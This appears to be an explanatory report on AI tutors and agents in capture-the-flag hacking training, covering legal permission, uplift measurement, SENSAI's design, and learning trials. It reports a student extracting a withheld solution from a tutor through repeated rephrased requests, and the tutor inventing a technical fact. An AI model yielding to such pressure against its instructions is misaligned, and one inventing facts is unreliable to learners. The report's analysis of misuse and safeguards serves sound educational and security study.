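# AI Tutors for Offensive Security Training and the Uplift They Give to Attackers

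## What do hacking exercises, AI tutors, dual use and uplift mean?

Offensive security is the practice of finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems with the owner's permission, so that the owner can fix them. People learn it mostly by attacking practice systems set up for that purpose. A learner who gets stuck can now turn at any hour to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for an explanation, a hint or, from the newest systems, the whole solution. An AI tutor is a language-model assistant that a teacher or platform has set up to help a learner solve an exercise without solving it for them.

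Much of the help that lets someone break into a practice system would also help them break into a real one. Researchers call the gain that AI gives a person "uplift", whether that person is a student or a criminal.

### Permission

The best-known form of offensive security is the penetration test, in which an organisation hires people to attack it. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a manual from the US standards agency NIST, describes testers who mimic real attacks, often against live systems, with common attacker tools. The method has four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, before any testing begins, the parties agree on the rules and the purpose of the test, and management documents its approval. Reporting runs alongside the other phases and ends in a list of weaknesses with advice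 on fixing them. Testers should check that the target addresses belong to the client, even when the client supplied them.

Without the planning phase, a penetration test would be a break-in. A tester who guesses a weak administrator password on a client's server types the same keystrokes as a criminal who guesses it.

In law, too, the distinction depends on permission. Under section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by using a computer with intent to gain access to a program or data, where the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Under section 17, access is unauthorised when the person is not entitled to control it and has no consent from anyone who is. Neither section depends on how the person got in. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance, recklessness about permission is not enough for the section 1 offence.

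Permission also has limits. In the Allison case, an employee with authority to access certain client accounts accessed data she knew was outside that authority. The House of Lords held that section 1 covered her conduct, but that an employee is guilty only if the employer has clearly defined the limits of their authority. Similarly, a penetration tester with consent to attack one server does not have consent to attack the server beside it.

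American prosecutors apply a similar test. Under the US Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy, last revised in May 2022, they charge someone with access "without authorization" only if nobody entitled to give permission had given it and the defendant knew the relevant facts. They should also decline to prosecute good-faith security research, which must be done solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, avoid harm, and produce results used mainly to make the machines and their users safer. A researcher who probes a product without asking first may therefore avoid prosecution, although the policy gives nobody a legal right. British researchers have complained for years that the 1990 Act leaves the legality of legitimate work in doubt. In May 2026 the government announced a rewrite, but according to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime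 law overhaul*, it had not yet published a draft or decided whether researchers would get a formal defence.

Learners on a practice platform can mostly ignore the question of consent, because the platform's owner has put the target there and invited them to attack it. Consent becomes an issue only when they try the same thing somewhere else.

### The exercise

The standard hacking exercise is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), in which a participant legally breaks into a practice system to recover a hidden text string called the flag. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) traces the format to the DEF CON hacker conference in the mid-1990s.

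In a typical exercise, the learner opens a web page that briefly describes the task and lets them start a small, isolated Linux machine. The flag is somewhere on that machine, but the obvious ways of reading it do not work. The learner looks around, guesses at the weakness, tries to exploit it, reads the error message and guesses again, which can take minutes or days. When an attempt works, the flag appears. The learner pastes it into the page, and the platform marks the challenge as solved.

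Hacking challenges may involve misused cryptography, web applications or digital forensics (reconstructing events from files, memory and network traffic). Others involve reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code, or "pwn", the community's name for exploiting bugs in a program's logic or memory handling. In Jeopardy competitions, teams solve separate challenges for points. In attack-defence competitions, they attack one another's services while protecting their own.

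CTFs spread from competitions into teaching long ago. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a required 15-week course for third-year computer science students at Arizona State University. The course's challenges, which run on the university's own platform, pwn.college, counted for 80% of the grade. Their descriptions gave less direction as the difficulty rose. picoCTF, from Carnegie Mellon University, is a free competition and practice site where many school pupils start. Hack The Box and TryHackMe are commercial platforms with large libraries of practice machines. TryHackMe leans towards guided lessons for beginners, while Hack The Box has traditionally left users to work things out themselves. Employers also use CTFs to train staff and assess their skills.

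A CTF is in some ways much easier to attack than a real network. Its designers guarantee that a way in exists, and in most exercises nobody is watching for intruders, whereas a penetration test partly tests whether the defenders notice. Success at CTFs is therefore only partial evidence that a person could attack a real organisation.

Offensive security is still hard for beginners to learn. Tompkins and colleagues describe learners who face unfamiliar tools and open-ended problems, get discouraged and sometimes give up the subject. Mentors could help, but people with the right expertise are much scarcer than in other branches of computing. AI tools now offer help where mentors are lacking.

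### Tutor, chatbot, agent

Suppose a learner sees a practice program crash on a very long input and doesn't know what to do next.

A tutor should reply with a hint or a question, such as where the program stores its input and what might be next to it in memory. SENSAI, the tutor at Arizona State, is instructed to act as a Socratic mentor and has no access to the solution.

A general chatbot has no teaching plan. It gives learners the explanations they ask for, and may well give them working code if they ask for that instead. Lisa Lam, then an undergraduate intern at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tried ChatGPT on a student competition in 2023 and judged it essentially a friendlier search engine. It could explain a Caesar cipher, in which every letter shifts a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but it failed to solve one she gave it, even after she tried several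 times to guide it. That failure is no longer a reliable guide to what chatbots can do.

An AI agent is a language model that runs tools and takes successive actions itself, with little human direction. Given the crashing program, an agent would run it, read the output, write and test code, and continue until it had the flag or ran out of attempts. Xi and colleagues organise CTF competitions for people using AI, and their rules distinguish agents from chatbots. A team working with a chatbot runs the tools itself and shares the decisions with the model. A team that enters an autonomous agent may start, stop and watch it, but may not step in while it works. Building such an agent takes much more skill than starting one that somebody else built. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research institute RAND, found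 that the AI of April 2026 made offensive capability much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had.

One underlying model can fill all of these roles. SENSAI, for example, ran on GPT-4o, which anyone could also use as a general chatbot. The roles differ in the instructions the model is given, the tools it can operate, and who chooses the next step. They also overlap, since a student who keeps pressing a tutor for one more hint may end up with hints that amount to an answer.

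### Dual use

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Password-cracking software is an example. Scarfone and colleagues recommend it to organisations that want to check whether their staff choose decent passwords, but a thief can also use it to recover passwords from a stolen password file.

A student who learns to exploit a memory bug in a university exercise has permission to do so. The student can then recognise the same kind of bug in other software, including software they have no permission to attack.

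British law has had to deal with dual use in "hacker tools". Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program in the belief that it is likely to assist a computer crime. The Crown Prosecution Service asks prosecutors to judge that likelihood by considering whether someone developed the tool solely to commit an offence, whether people use it widely for legitimate purposes, and whether it is sold through legitimate channels. The audience also matters. A supplier who circulates a tool to a closed, vetted list of security professionals is in a different position from one who posts it openly.

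These are sensible questions, but a general-purpose chatbot easily passes most of them, as does a textbook. Nearly everything in offensive security is dual-use, so the label is not very informative. We still need to measure how much a given kind of help adds, and for whom.

### Uplift

Uplift is the change in what a person can achieve with AI, compared with what they could achieve without it. For a task that people either complete or fail, the usual calculation is a subtraction:

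uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI, but with ordinary resources such as web search

It is easy to forget that uplift depends on what attackers could do without AI, and they can already find a good deal of hacking knowledge online. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) count as uplift only what people achieve beyond what the internet alone allows.

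Suppose 100 people try an exercise with web search, and 30 succeed. Another 100, similar in every relevant way, try it with web search and an AI model, and 45 succeed. The uplift is 45% minus 30%, or 15 percentage points. In relative terms, the success rate is 1.5 times as high, an increase of 50%. Now suppose a third group of 100 has neither AI nor web search, and 10 succeed. With that group as the baseline, the uplift would be 35 points, but 20 of those points would come from web search.

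The same ratio can correspond to very different gains in percentage points. Rises from 30% to 45% and from 2% to 3% are both 1.5-fold, but the first is a gain of 15 points and the second a gain of one. If 10,000 people attempt the task, the first rise produces 1,500 additional successes and the second produces 100. Points are therefore better for estimating how many more capable attackers there might be. Ratios are more natural for speed, which has no ceiling of 100%. Some studies report odds ratios instead. For the rise from 30% to 45%, the odds go from 30:70 to 45:55, a ratio of about 1.9, which a careless reader could mistake for a near-doubling of the success rate. The 100% ceiling also complicates comparisons between novices and experts, since a group that already succeeds 90% of the time cannot gain 15 points however good the AI is.

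Chance also affects the measured uplift. With 40 people in each group, success rates of 30% and 45% mean 12 successes against 18, and the 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about −6 to +36 points, which is compatible with no effect or a very large one. With 400 people in each group, the same rates give an interval of roughly 8 to 22 points.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports uplift in completing attacks in percentage points and gains in speed as ratios. Most of its estimates are statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Measured uplift can even be negative. In the randomised trial of 153 participants described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of those with AI completed a laboratory workflow, against 6.6% of those with the internet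 alone. The difference of −1.4 percentage points is well within what chance would produce.

### With the AI and after it

The formula covers only assisted performance, which is what a person can do while using the AI. Retained skill is what the same person can still do once the AI is gone, and we can't measure it from any amount of data on assisted performance.

To find out, someone would have to bring both groups of 100 back a month later and give them a new exercise of similar difficulty to do without AI. Suppose the people who practised with web search now succeed 40% of the time. If those who practised with AI also succeed 40% of the time, the AI helped them on the day but taught them nothing extra. If they succeed 50% of the time, it did teach them something extra. If they succeed only 30% of the time, the AI had most likely been doing their practice for them.

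Tompkins and colleagues measure performance as the average share of challenges that students complete in a course where the tutor is always available, so they are measuring assisted performance. Students may well be learning too, but a completion rate cannot establish that.

A teacher cares mainly about retained skill. Attackers have less reason to, because they can use AI during an attack as long as it stays available. The AI company can reduce an attacker's assisted performance by closing the account or tightening its safeguards (the training, filters and account rules that block harmful requests). It can't do this with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, and it can't remove what a person has already learned. A tutor that teaches well therefore gives people an ability that no company can later withdraw, even if an agent that teaches them nothing would help them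 far more in the short term.

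## How does an AI tutor for hacking exercises work?

An AI tutor is mostly an ordinary language model that receives extra text along with each question. The best-documented example in offensive security is SENSAI, the Arizona State tutor. *SENSAI* (Nelson, Doupé and Shoshitaishvili, 2025) describes the tutor's design, including its standing instructions, after a year in which 2,742 learners used it.

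### One question through SENSAI

Suppose a student is writing a short program in assembly language, the human-readable form of a processor's instructions. The student tries to build it, gets an error message and types a question into a chat window.

A student might ask only "why doesn't this work?", which nobody could answer without seeing the work. SENSAI therefore also uses the student's workspace. Everyone on pwn.college works on a Linux system on the platform's servers, so the platform can record their activity. One monitor, attached to the core of the operating system, copies everything that appears in the student's terminals. Another records each change to the student's files. When a student asks a question, SENSAI adds the recent terminal text and the latest saved file to the request. Students can switch this off, but Tompkins and colleagues found they rarely did.

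The request also contains the earlier conversation about the challenge and a page of standing instructions. Under these instructions, the model should guide the student with probing questions, avoid giving answers directly and turn down requests unrelated to the challenge. When in doubt, it should send the student to the platform's Discord chat community. The instructions also include the challenge's description and an explanation of how the flag works.

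All of this goes to the underlying model, GPT-4o, which writes its output in two parts. The first is reasoning that the student never sees, which the developers ask for because it tends to improve the answer. The second is the reply. After reading it, the student changes the program and may ask again, in which case SENSAI builds a new request with a fresh copy of the terminal and the file.

The tutor drops old copies to save money, since text going into the model made up about 80% of the bill. The year's 178,074 messages cost $1,979, or roughly one cent each. Without the old copies, the model can't compare the current file with the version from three questions ago unless the conversation mentions the difference. The conversation starts over when the student restarts the challenge or moves to another.

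The workspace text can supply details that a beginner leaves out. One learner pasted part of a Python error report but omitted the line that stated the error. An experienced peer on Discord had failed to work out the fault, but the terminal record contained the rest of the report, and SENSAI's reply addressed the fault.

Nelson and colleagues also measured how long learners took to solve a challenge after their last exchange with SENSAI. The median was 3 minutes 55 seconds when the terminal or file had changed before every message, and 7 minutes 20 seconds when there was no workspace text. At the 65th percentile, where the problems were presumably harder, the times were about 11 minutes and about 48 minutes, respectively.

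That is weaker evidence for the workspace text than it seems. A learner who tries something before every question is probably more engaged, or closer to the answer, than one with an empty terminal. Sessions that included workspace text at some point took a median of 7 minutes 5 seconds, barely less than sessions with none. Switching the text on and off at random would be a much better test.

The extra text can also mislead the model. SENSAI's instructions describe a learner who must manipulate a program to reach the flag, and the model tended to assume that every challenge contained a weakness. Some challenges only require the student to write a small program or send a particular network packet. Students who understood the task could correct the tutor, but beginners might not. In another session, SENSAI told a student that the practice system used its own simplified numbering for requests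 to the operating system. It had made this up, despite the instruction about doubtful cases.

### Why the tutor has no answer key

SENSAI isn't given the solution to a challenge, though a human teaching assistant would normally have it. Nelson and colleagues accept that the solution could make SENSAI a much better guide, but they left it out because they expected students on a security course to try to trick the tutor into revealing anything hidden. They add any extra information that students may see to the challenge itself, so that both the tutor and the students get it. Leaving out the solution is a sensible precaution, but they did not test SENSAI against a version that had it.

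Leaving out the answer key also doesn't stop a capable model from working out the answer, so only the instruction to hold back keeps it from giving that answer to the student. Tompkins and colleagues found that the tutor usually resisted when students asked for a complete solution. One student on a cryptography challenge asked six times, with minor variations, and eventually got enough help to finish it.

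In spring 2025, GPT-4o could not solve many of the harder exercises, so it could not give away their solutions. Newer systems are far more capable. In *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on a beginner-oriented university competition after it had ended. The agent fetched every challenge and solved 20 of them in under ten minutes. A tutor with that ability could work out the solutions to most beginner exercises, even if nobody supplied them.

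The Socratic instruction has somewhat better support. Tompkins and colleagues chose it partly because of a large experiment by Bastani and others, in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later did worse on unaided exams than students with no access. A more guarded tutor reduced the harm. The experiment did not involve hacking, and nobody has yet repeated it in a security course.

In *EDUHints 2.0* (Wolff, Cook and colleagues, 2026), an instructor instead reviews the model's hints before students see them. The instructor looks through students' recent commands, picks someone who seems stuck and has the model draft a hint, then sends it, discards it or asks for another. This should keep bad hints, and hints that give too much away, from reaching students. But students have to wait for an instructor to approve each hint, and the project was partly meant to address the fact that instructors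 can't be available around the clock. The model is small enough to run on a modest computer, which keeps student data in-house. In class, it had trouble following students' progress and sometimes stayed focused on a question from the start of the exercise.

### Commercial tutors

The big training platforms now have their own tutors. Most public information about them comes from announcements and help pages, which describe intentions and features but report no trials.

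TryHackMe introduced its tutor, Echo, in September 2025 in *How AI Is Changing the Way We Learn Cybersecurity (Introducing Echo)*. Hack The Box's *Bringing AI-augmented learning to your cyber journey* announced a trial version of a tutor called HTB Coach in June 2026. OffSec, which runs the OSCP penetration-testing certification, offers its tutor KAI to people enrolled on two courses, and a broader version, KAI LE, to business customers. Immersive and RangeForce built their tutors on OpenAI's technology. Sam Dickison explains Immersive's assistant to customers in *Boosting Cyber Readiness Together*. RangeForce's *Beside every great defender is AI Tutor* describes its tutor as being for people learning to defend networks.

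| Tutor | Help it gives | What it can draw on | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo, from TryHackMe | Hints "without spoilers", explanations, feedback on mistakes | The learner's current task and activity in the lab | TryHackMe's labs and courses |
| HTB Coach, from Hack The Box | Explanations, summaries, quizzes | The section the learner is reading | Hack The Box's course material |
| KAI, from OffSec | Explanations, guidance on end-of-module exercises | Course material, screenshots from supported labs | No challenge labs, no exams |
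| KAI LE, from OffSec | Explanations, scripts and configurations on request | All of OffSec's learning modules | No questions about specific labs or exercises, no exams |
| In-lab assistant, from Immersive | Hints, explanations, summaries of the task | Snapshots of the lab machine, the last seven questions | The current lab only, no adaptive assessments |
| AI Tutor, from RangeForce | Answers, explanations, live research | Screenshots, the internet, the user's past activity | None stated |

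Immersive's assistant is the most similar to SENSAI. It receives the state of the practice machine and is supposed to give hints when a learner asks outright for the answer. OffSec's KAI LE is the least similar. OffSec's examples of good requests include one for a script that finds database servers on a network and gathers basic information about them. A penetration tester might well need such a script at work, but a learner who receives it has not had to write it.

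OffSec and Immersive also make the tutor unavailable in some of the places where they test people. This is more reliable than instructing it not to reveal answers, though learners can still use a different model.

### Connecting an agent

Hack The Box also lets learners bring their own AI. *Integrating AI tools into cyber team assessments* (b3rt0ll0, 2025), a post on the company's blog, explains that the connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to operate other software. A player generates a personal token and gives it to an AI tool such as Claude, which can then read challenges, start and stop the practice machines and submit flags. Because the player supplies the model, a teacher may not have instructed it to hold anything back.

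*Attack of the Agents* (b3rt0ll0 and pzyc0, 2025) reports that the winner of a small internal event, who had no cybersecurity background, finished ten easy or very easy challenges in 38 minutes with AI assistance. It gives the average in the Hack The Box community as 4.3 hours. One AI agent solved four of the ten challenges with minimal initial input from a person. The company was promoting the connection at the time, and nobody at the event did the same challenges without AI. The event also measured assisted performance rather than retained skill.

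Learners can also divide the work with the model more deliberately. Xi and colleagues describe a student team that asked a language model to list the likely types of weakness in a challenge rather than to find the flag. The students chose the most feasible path, followed it and checked the result themselves. This leaves the practical work to the learners, though the model still does much of the diagnosis.

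Event organisers decide whether to allow the connection, and Hack The Box's *MCP Server options for admins* lists three settings. "Disabled", the default, forbids AI. "Enabled" leaves the choice to participants, and "MCP Only" admits only players who use the connection. Disabling the connection doesn't stop participants from using a chatbot in another browser tab, so b3rt0ll0's suggestion that instructors can turn the AI off to test raw skill is too optimistic for unsupervised events.

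### What the design does to misuse

A tutor that gives only hints should offer an attacker less immediate uplift than one that writes scripts, and much less than an agent, because probing questions are a slow way to get a working attack on a real system. This is an inference, since the SENSAI studies followed learners through set challenges and did not measure attacks on anything else.

The main reason to make a tutor hold back is that it helps the student learn. Holding back probably does little to hinder attackers, because they can use a general chatbot instead. The solutions to exercises aren't especially secret either. Hack The Box's *New in-platform HTB Academy Solutions* offers annual subscribers a step-by-step guide to every question in its modules.

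Confining the tutor to a practice machine seems more useful against misuse. SENSAI's main advantage over an ordinary chatbot is the workspace text, which the platform can collect only from its own machines. A student working on somebody else's website from a personal laptop would have to describe everything by hand, and would lose that advantage. This limit comes from the architecture and doesn't depend on the model refusing requests.

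The instruction to decline unrelated requests is a weaker barrier, because a question about how a bug works is on topic in a lab about that kind of bug, and the answer can help with real attacks as well as the exercise. We also don't know how often the tutor refuses requests about outside targets, because Tompkins and colleagues studied what students asked and left the tutor's responses to future work.

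Loosening these limits can help learners. RangeForce's tutor can look up the criminal groups behind a piece of malware while someone is studying it, which a tutor confined to the lab could not do. A learner's own agent has even fewer limits. Hack The Box's connection lets the agent operate only Hack The Box's exercises, but the agent may have other tools, and the learner can use it against other targets. The AI company's safeguards are then the main restriction.

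In *Hackerbot*, Schreuders, Shaw and colleagues describe a far more restricted chatbot from 2018, which played the attacker in a course with 77 students. It warned each student, attacked that student's practice machines with commands the teachers had written in advance, and usually gave the student a flag for completing the defensive or investigative task. Students could ask it to list its attacks or skip to one, but it couldn't invent new ones. The 34 students who answered a survey were broadly positive. Hackerbot would have been nearly useless to a real attacker, but it also couldn't examine a student's broken program and explain the error.

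Platforms also differ in what they record. Nelson and colleagues, who reviewed hundreds of SENSAI sessions, suggest that instructors could use such records to find out where a class keeps getting stuck. According to OffSec's *AI Powered Learning Tools for Enterprise Teams FAQ*, a company's administrator can switch KAI off for the whole team, whatever individual members have agreed to.

Records might also discourage misuse or help to trace it, but the companies' privacy assurances may make learners seem more anonymous than they are. OffSec says that KAI cannot retrieve a learner's identity, and Immersive's AI service stores only an account identifier. Learners have accounts on both platforms, so the platform can presumably identify who asked a question even when the model cannot.

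Hack The Box's connection has the opposite weakness. Each token belongs to an account, but Hack The Box doesn't receive the player's conversation with the model. That conversation stays with the company that runs the model, or on the player's own computer if the model is open-weight. b3rt0ll0 calls the arrangement auditable because all the AI traffic passes through one point, but that traffic consists of requests to Hack The Box, such as starting a machine or submitting a flag.

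We can only guess how much any of this deters attackers. Anyone who worries about leaving a record can choose a different tool, so logging would mostly catch careless people. Heavy monitoring could also put off honest learners. At workshops, Nelson and colleagues saw people ask SENSAI simple questions even with a human tutor in the room, because they didn't want to bother the tutor.

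## Do students learn more with an AI tutor?

We don't know whether security students learn more with an AI tutor, because nobody has published a trial in which only some students on a hacking course get the tutor and all of them are then tested without AI. The best evidence so far is a semester of records from Arizona State, which show how students used the AI tutor SENSAI and how often they went on to solve the challenge. Trials in other subjects have tested students after taking the AI away, with mixed results.

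### What students asked for

Tompkins and colleagues followed 309 of the 720 students enrolled in the Arizona State course in spring 2025. In the end-of-semester survey, 77% said they had known little or nothing about security beforehand. The 309 students sent 142,526 queries to SENSAI, which ran on GPT-4o at the time. The researchers counted everything a student asked about one challenge as a single conversation, which gave 25,261 conversations covering 383 of the course's 396 challenges.

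Two researchers classified 4,000 queries by hand to settle on a set of categories. A newer model, GPT-5.2, closely matched the human classifications on test samples and then classified all the queries.

| Kind of query | Share | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and fixing | 34.7% | Why a program crashes, or whether an approach is right |
| Providing information | 21.8% | Pasted code or output, or something the student noticed |
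| Carrying out a step | 17.2% | How to do one specific thing, or a request for a piece of code |
| Getting unstuck | 13.3% | What to do next |
| Understanding | 7.8% | What a concept means or why something works |
| Asking for the solution | 3.5% | A complete script or list of commands |
| Other | 1.7% | Thanks, complaints, course administration |

Only 3.5% of queries asked for the solution, which is encouraging because teachers worry most about students handing the work over. But this percentage understates how often students tried, since between about one in eight and one in four conversations of four or more queries contained at least one such request, depending on the style of the conversation. Students can also get a solution in pieces by asking how to do each step, and they could have asked a different chatbot for the answer. The university's rules forbade using other chatbots, but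 the researchers could not check whether students did.

### Which conversations ended in a solved challenge

Just over half of the conversations (53.7%) had three queries or fewer. Tompkins and colleagues sorted the longer ones into two groups of similar size, using a statistical model of which kinds of query tend to follow which.

In proactive conversations, students tended to arrive with a partial solution or a specific question. One student, whose password looked right but kept failing, worked out that a stray line ending was the cause and asked how to put the password in a file and pass the file to the challenge. In reactive conversations, students more often started confused, pasted in code and error messages, and waited for the tutor to find the problem. Some repeated this cycle many times.

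Students solved the challenge in 94.6% of short conversations, 90.7% of proactive ones and 87.5% of reactive ones. The gap between styles was under 1 percentage point in the first module, which covered Linux, and 14.3 points in the last, which covered memory bugs.

When Tompkins and colleagues compared proactive and reactive conversations within each module and allowed for differences between students, completion rates did not differ significantly in any of the nine modules. The closest to significance was computer architecture, with a p-value of 0.058. The study may have been too small to detect a real difference in the later modules, since the one on memory bugs had fewer than 250 conversations of each style. Tompkins and colleagues sensibly advise students to interpret an error message before pasting it, but the completion rates give this advice little support.

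Short conversations did significantly better than reactive ones in eight modules, and better than proactive ones in six. This probably reflects differences in the problems more than in the students, since a conversation is likely to be short when the challenge is easy or the student has nearly finished. The analysis controlled for the module but not for the individual challenge, and challenges get harder within a module.

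The differences are also smaller than they sound. Tompkins and colleagues report odds ratios as low as 0.27 for reactive conversations compared with short ones. That means the odds of completion are 73% lower, though the paper describes it as a roughly 73% lower chance. If students solve the challenge after 99% of short conversations, an odds ratio of 0.27 means they solve it after about 96% of reactive ones.

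### What students thought of the tutor

The survey analysis covers 293 of the students. Of these, 55.6% agreed that the tutor helped them understand concepts, and 51.5% that it helped them complete challenges. Slightly under half said it helped them find bugs or clear up confusion, and 40.6% felt they could trust its responses.

Students who compared SENSAI with the course's human teaching assistants mostly rated it worse. About 61% thought it worse at clearing up confusion, 58% at explaining concepts and 50% at finding bugs. They liked that it was always available, and a few said they felt less judged. Opinions were most divided on debugging, the most common reason for consulting the tutor. Students said it caught syntax errors but often could not explain why a program was failing.

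More than half (53.6%) stopped using the tutor at some point or used it less. The most common reason, given by 77 students, was that it could not handle harder challenges, and many of them said the drop came between the fifth and seventh modules. The usage records fit this fairly well. Students consulted SENSAI on about 15% of challenges in the Linux module, 35% in the sixth module (network security), and 14% in the last, based on dividing the conversations in each module by the number of students and challenges. Other students complained of repetitive or wrong answers, and ten worried that relying on the tutor would hold back their learning.

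Students' belief that the tutor helped them understand is weak evidence that it did. The AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, describes a trial in which 344 English pupils studied two passages by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. The pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, but those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least.

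### Why the study cannot show learning

The Arizona State study's main problem is that it had no group without access to the tutor. Every student in the course could use SENSAI, including those who declined to take part in the research. We therefore can't say how many challenges they would have solved with only lectures, teaching assistants and each other. The researchers say ethical constraints prevented them from assigning or denying access.

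The study also had no test without AI, so it measured only assisted performance. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) suggests that this can be misleading. In its experiment, people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. Their performance with AI systematically overestimated how well they did after it was removed.

The participants were volunteers who had finished the course, used the tutor at least once and filled in a survey. Their median completion rate was within 4.8 percentage points of the whole class's in every module, so this selection matters less than one might expect. But the survey excluded students who had dropped out, and they may have had the most trouble with the tutor.

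An earlier evaluation by SENSAI's developers has similar weaknesses. Nelson and colleagues compared learners who asked SENSAI for help with learners who asked in the platform's Discord community. Half of the SENSAI group solved the challenge within 23 minutes of first asking, while the median for Discord was 1 hour 43 minutes. Some of that difference is time spent waiting for a person to reply. The developers point out that learners may also have taken harder problems to Discord after SENSAI failed to help. In their survey, 83% of respondents agreed that SENSAI helped them learn, but only 42 of the 2,742 users responded.

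Much stronger models than GPT-4o have appeared since both studies, so the complaint about harder challenges may already be out of date. A stronger model could explain a memory bug properly, where GPT-4o kept repeating itself, but it could also do more of the student's work. Either would probably raise the completion rate, making it an even poorer measure of learning than it was in 2025.

### One novice with an agent

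SENSAI at least tries to make students do the work themselves. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), a case study from the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, followed a beginner who learned with an AI agent instead. The beginner was one of the authors, an undergraduate with about six years' experience running computer systems. She had taken one university course in security and had never tried a capture-the-flag challenge.

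She used Cybersecurity AI, an open-source framework that lets a language model operate hacking tools, mostly with Claude models from 2024 and early 2025. After some practice, she solved four of the five challenges she attempted from Austria's national competition. For comparison, the study surveyed 29 people who had tried the same competition.

Of the four challenges she solved, two took her less time than the survey average and one took slightly more. The fourth took seven hours, against an average of less than two, partly because the agent could not use the debugger properly and she had to do a calculation by hand. She spent ten hours and 20 attempts on the challenge she failed.

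On every challenge she made more attempts than the average respondent and spent less time on each. Schachner and Wachter suggest that agents may therefore help beginners practise strategy, because they can try many approaches quickly. That is possible, but an agent that guesses a lot would produce the same numbers.

Her account of getting started is the more useful part of the study. Beforehand, she thought hacking was for an elite and had no idea where to begin with a challenge. The agent laid out possible approaches and broke the problem into steps, which made the work less overwhelming. By the end, she felt she could do beginner-level tasks on her own, though she might still need help with advanced ones.

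Nobody tested whether she could. A single case also can't show how far she would have got in the same period, nearly a year, with a good book and a patient friend. Her background makes her an unusual novice, as the authors acknowledge, and she was describing her own progress to a co-author who had supervised her thesis. The comparison group is also weak, because as few as four people reported on some challenges, all reports were from memory, and most respondents had some experience using AI in their own work. The study shows that one technically skilled beginner found an agent helpful, and it gives a believable explanation of why.

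### Trials that take the AI away

The evidence of cause and effect comes from outside security. For their review, Walker and colleagues drew on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI in education and found only 52 with strong causal evidence. Most of these 52 are randomised trials, 42 concern AI tools for students, and none is about hacking. Schwartz (2026), who reported on the review for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, notes that nearly all the findings came with caveats.

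Other summaries of this research are more positive but less trustworthy. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 studies that pool the results of earlier research on AI in education. All 39 had reached a positive conclusion, and the audit found serious flaws in them. Individual trials are a better guide, especially those that gave students a test without AI. The table lists five from the Stanford review.

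| Students | Studied or practised with | Comparison group | Result on a test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 in Turkish high schools | GPT-4, for maths practice | No AI | Scores 17% lower |
| 211 US undergraduates | Generative AI, on an unfamiliar technical topic | Traditional resources | Higher scores, both at once and a week later |
| 179 US undergraduates, mostly engineers | ChatGPT, for three days on machine learning | Resources without AI | Higher scores |
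| 85 Brazilian business undergraduates | ChatGPT, to prepare a presentation | Traditional resources | Lower scores 45 days later |
| 22 US programmers, novice or intermediate | GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant | A human partner | No better about a week later |

The Turkish trial is the experiment by Bastani and others that influenced SENSAI's design. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better than the comparison group on the practice problems but 17% worse on the exam. The practice scores alone would have made the AI look like a great success, and a completion rate can mislead in the same way because it also measures only practice.

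In the two American trials on technical topics, by contrast, students who used general chatbots to learn something new knew more afterwards than those who used other resources. Walker and colleagues think the results may differ because students learn when they ask AI to explain things, but not when they ask it to produce the work. In the trial with 211 undergraduates, the gains lasted better among those who used AI mainly for explanations than among those who used it mainly to draft an essay. But the students chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn in the first place.

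Another possible explanation is that the Brazilian students who used ChatGPT remembered less because they had studied less. They reported spending 3.2 hours on their presentation, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. A hacking tutor could have the same effect if it helps students finish a challenge in a tenth of the time, unless they spend the saved time on more challenges.

The programming trials are closest to hacking, but they tend to be small. In one trial of 24 Canadian undergraduates, beginners did better on a coding task with ChatGPT but did not understand it any better. In the Copilot trial, performance fell more from the assisted task to the unaided retest when the help came from Copilot than when it came from a person. Schachner and Wachter also cite an experiment in which people who used AI for tasks requiring an unfamiliar software library learned less about the library and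 saved hardly any time.

In a much larger trial, 770 Taiwanese high school students took a five-month Python course with the same GPT-4o tutor, but some received exercises in an order that adapted to their performance. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an unaided exam, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The trial didn't test whether the tutor itself helped, because everyone had it. The result suggests that the exercises deserve as much attention as the tutor.

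### Hints or answers?

Most hacking tutors give hints because their designers assume that students learn more when they work out the answer themselves. The Turkish trial partly supports this. Its more guarded tutor, which gave hints based on teachers' guidance, largely avoided the fall in exam scores, but that doesn't show that students learned more with the tutor than they would have without it.

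Other trials are less favourable to hints. In one, 199 American college students received AI feedback on work they had submitted. The AI either gave the correct answer and an explanation straight away, or offered encouragement and hints first. The students who got the answer straight away scored higher afterwards. They had presumably already attempted the work themselves, and an answer may do less harm after an honest attempt than before one.

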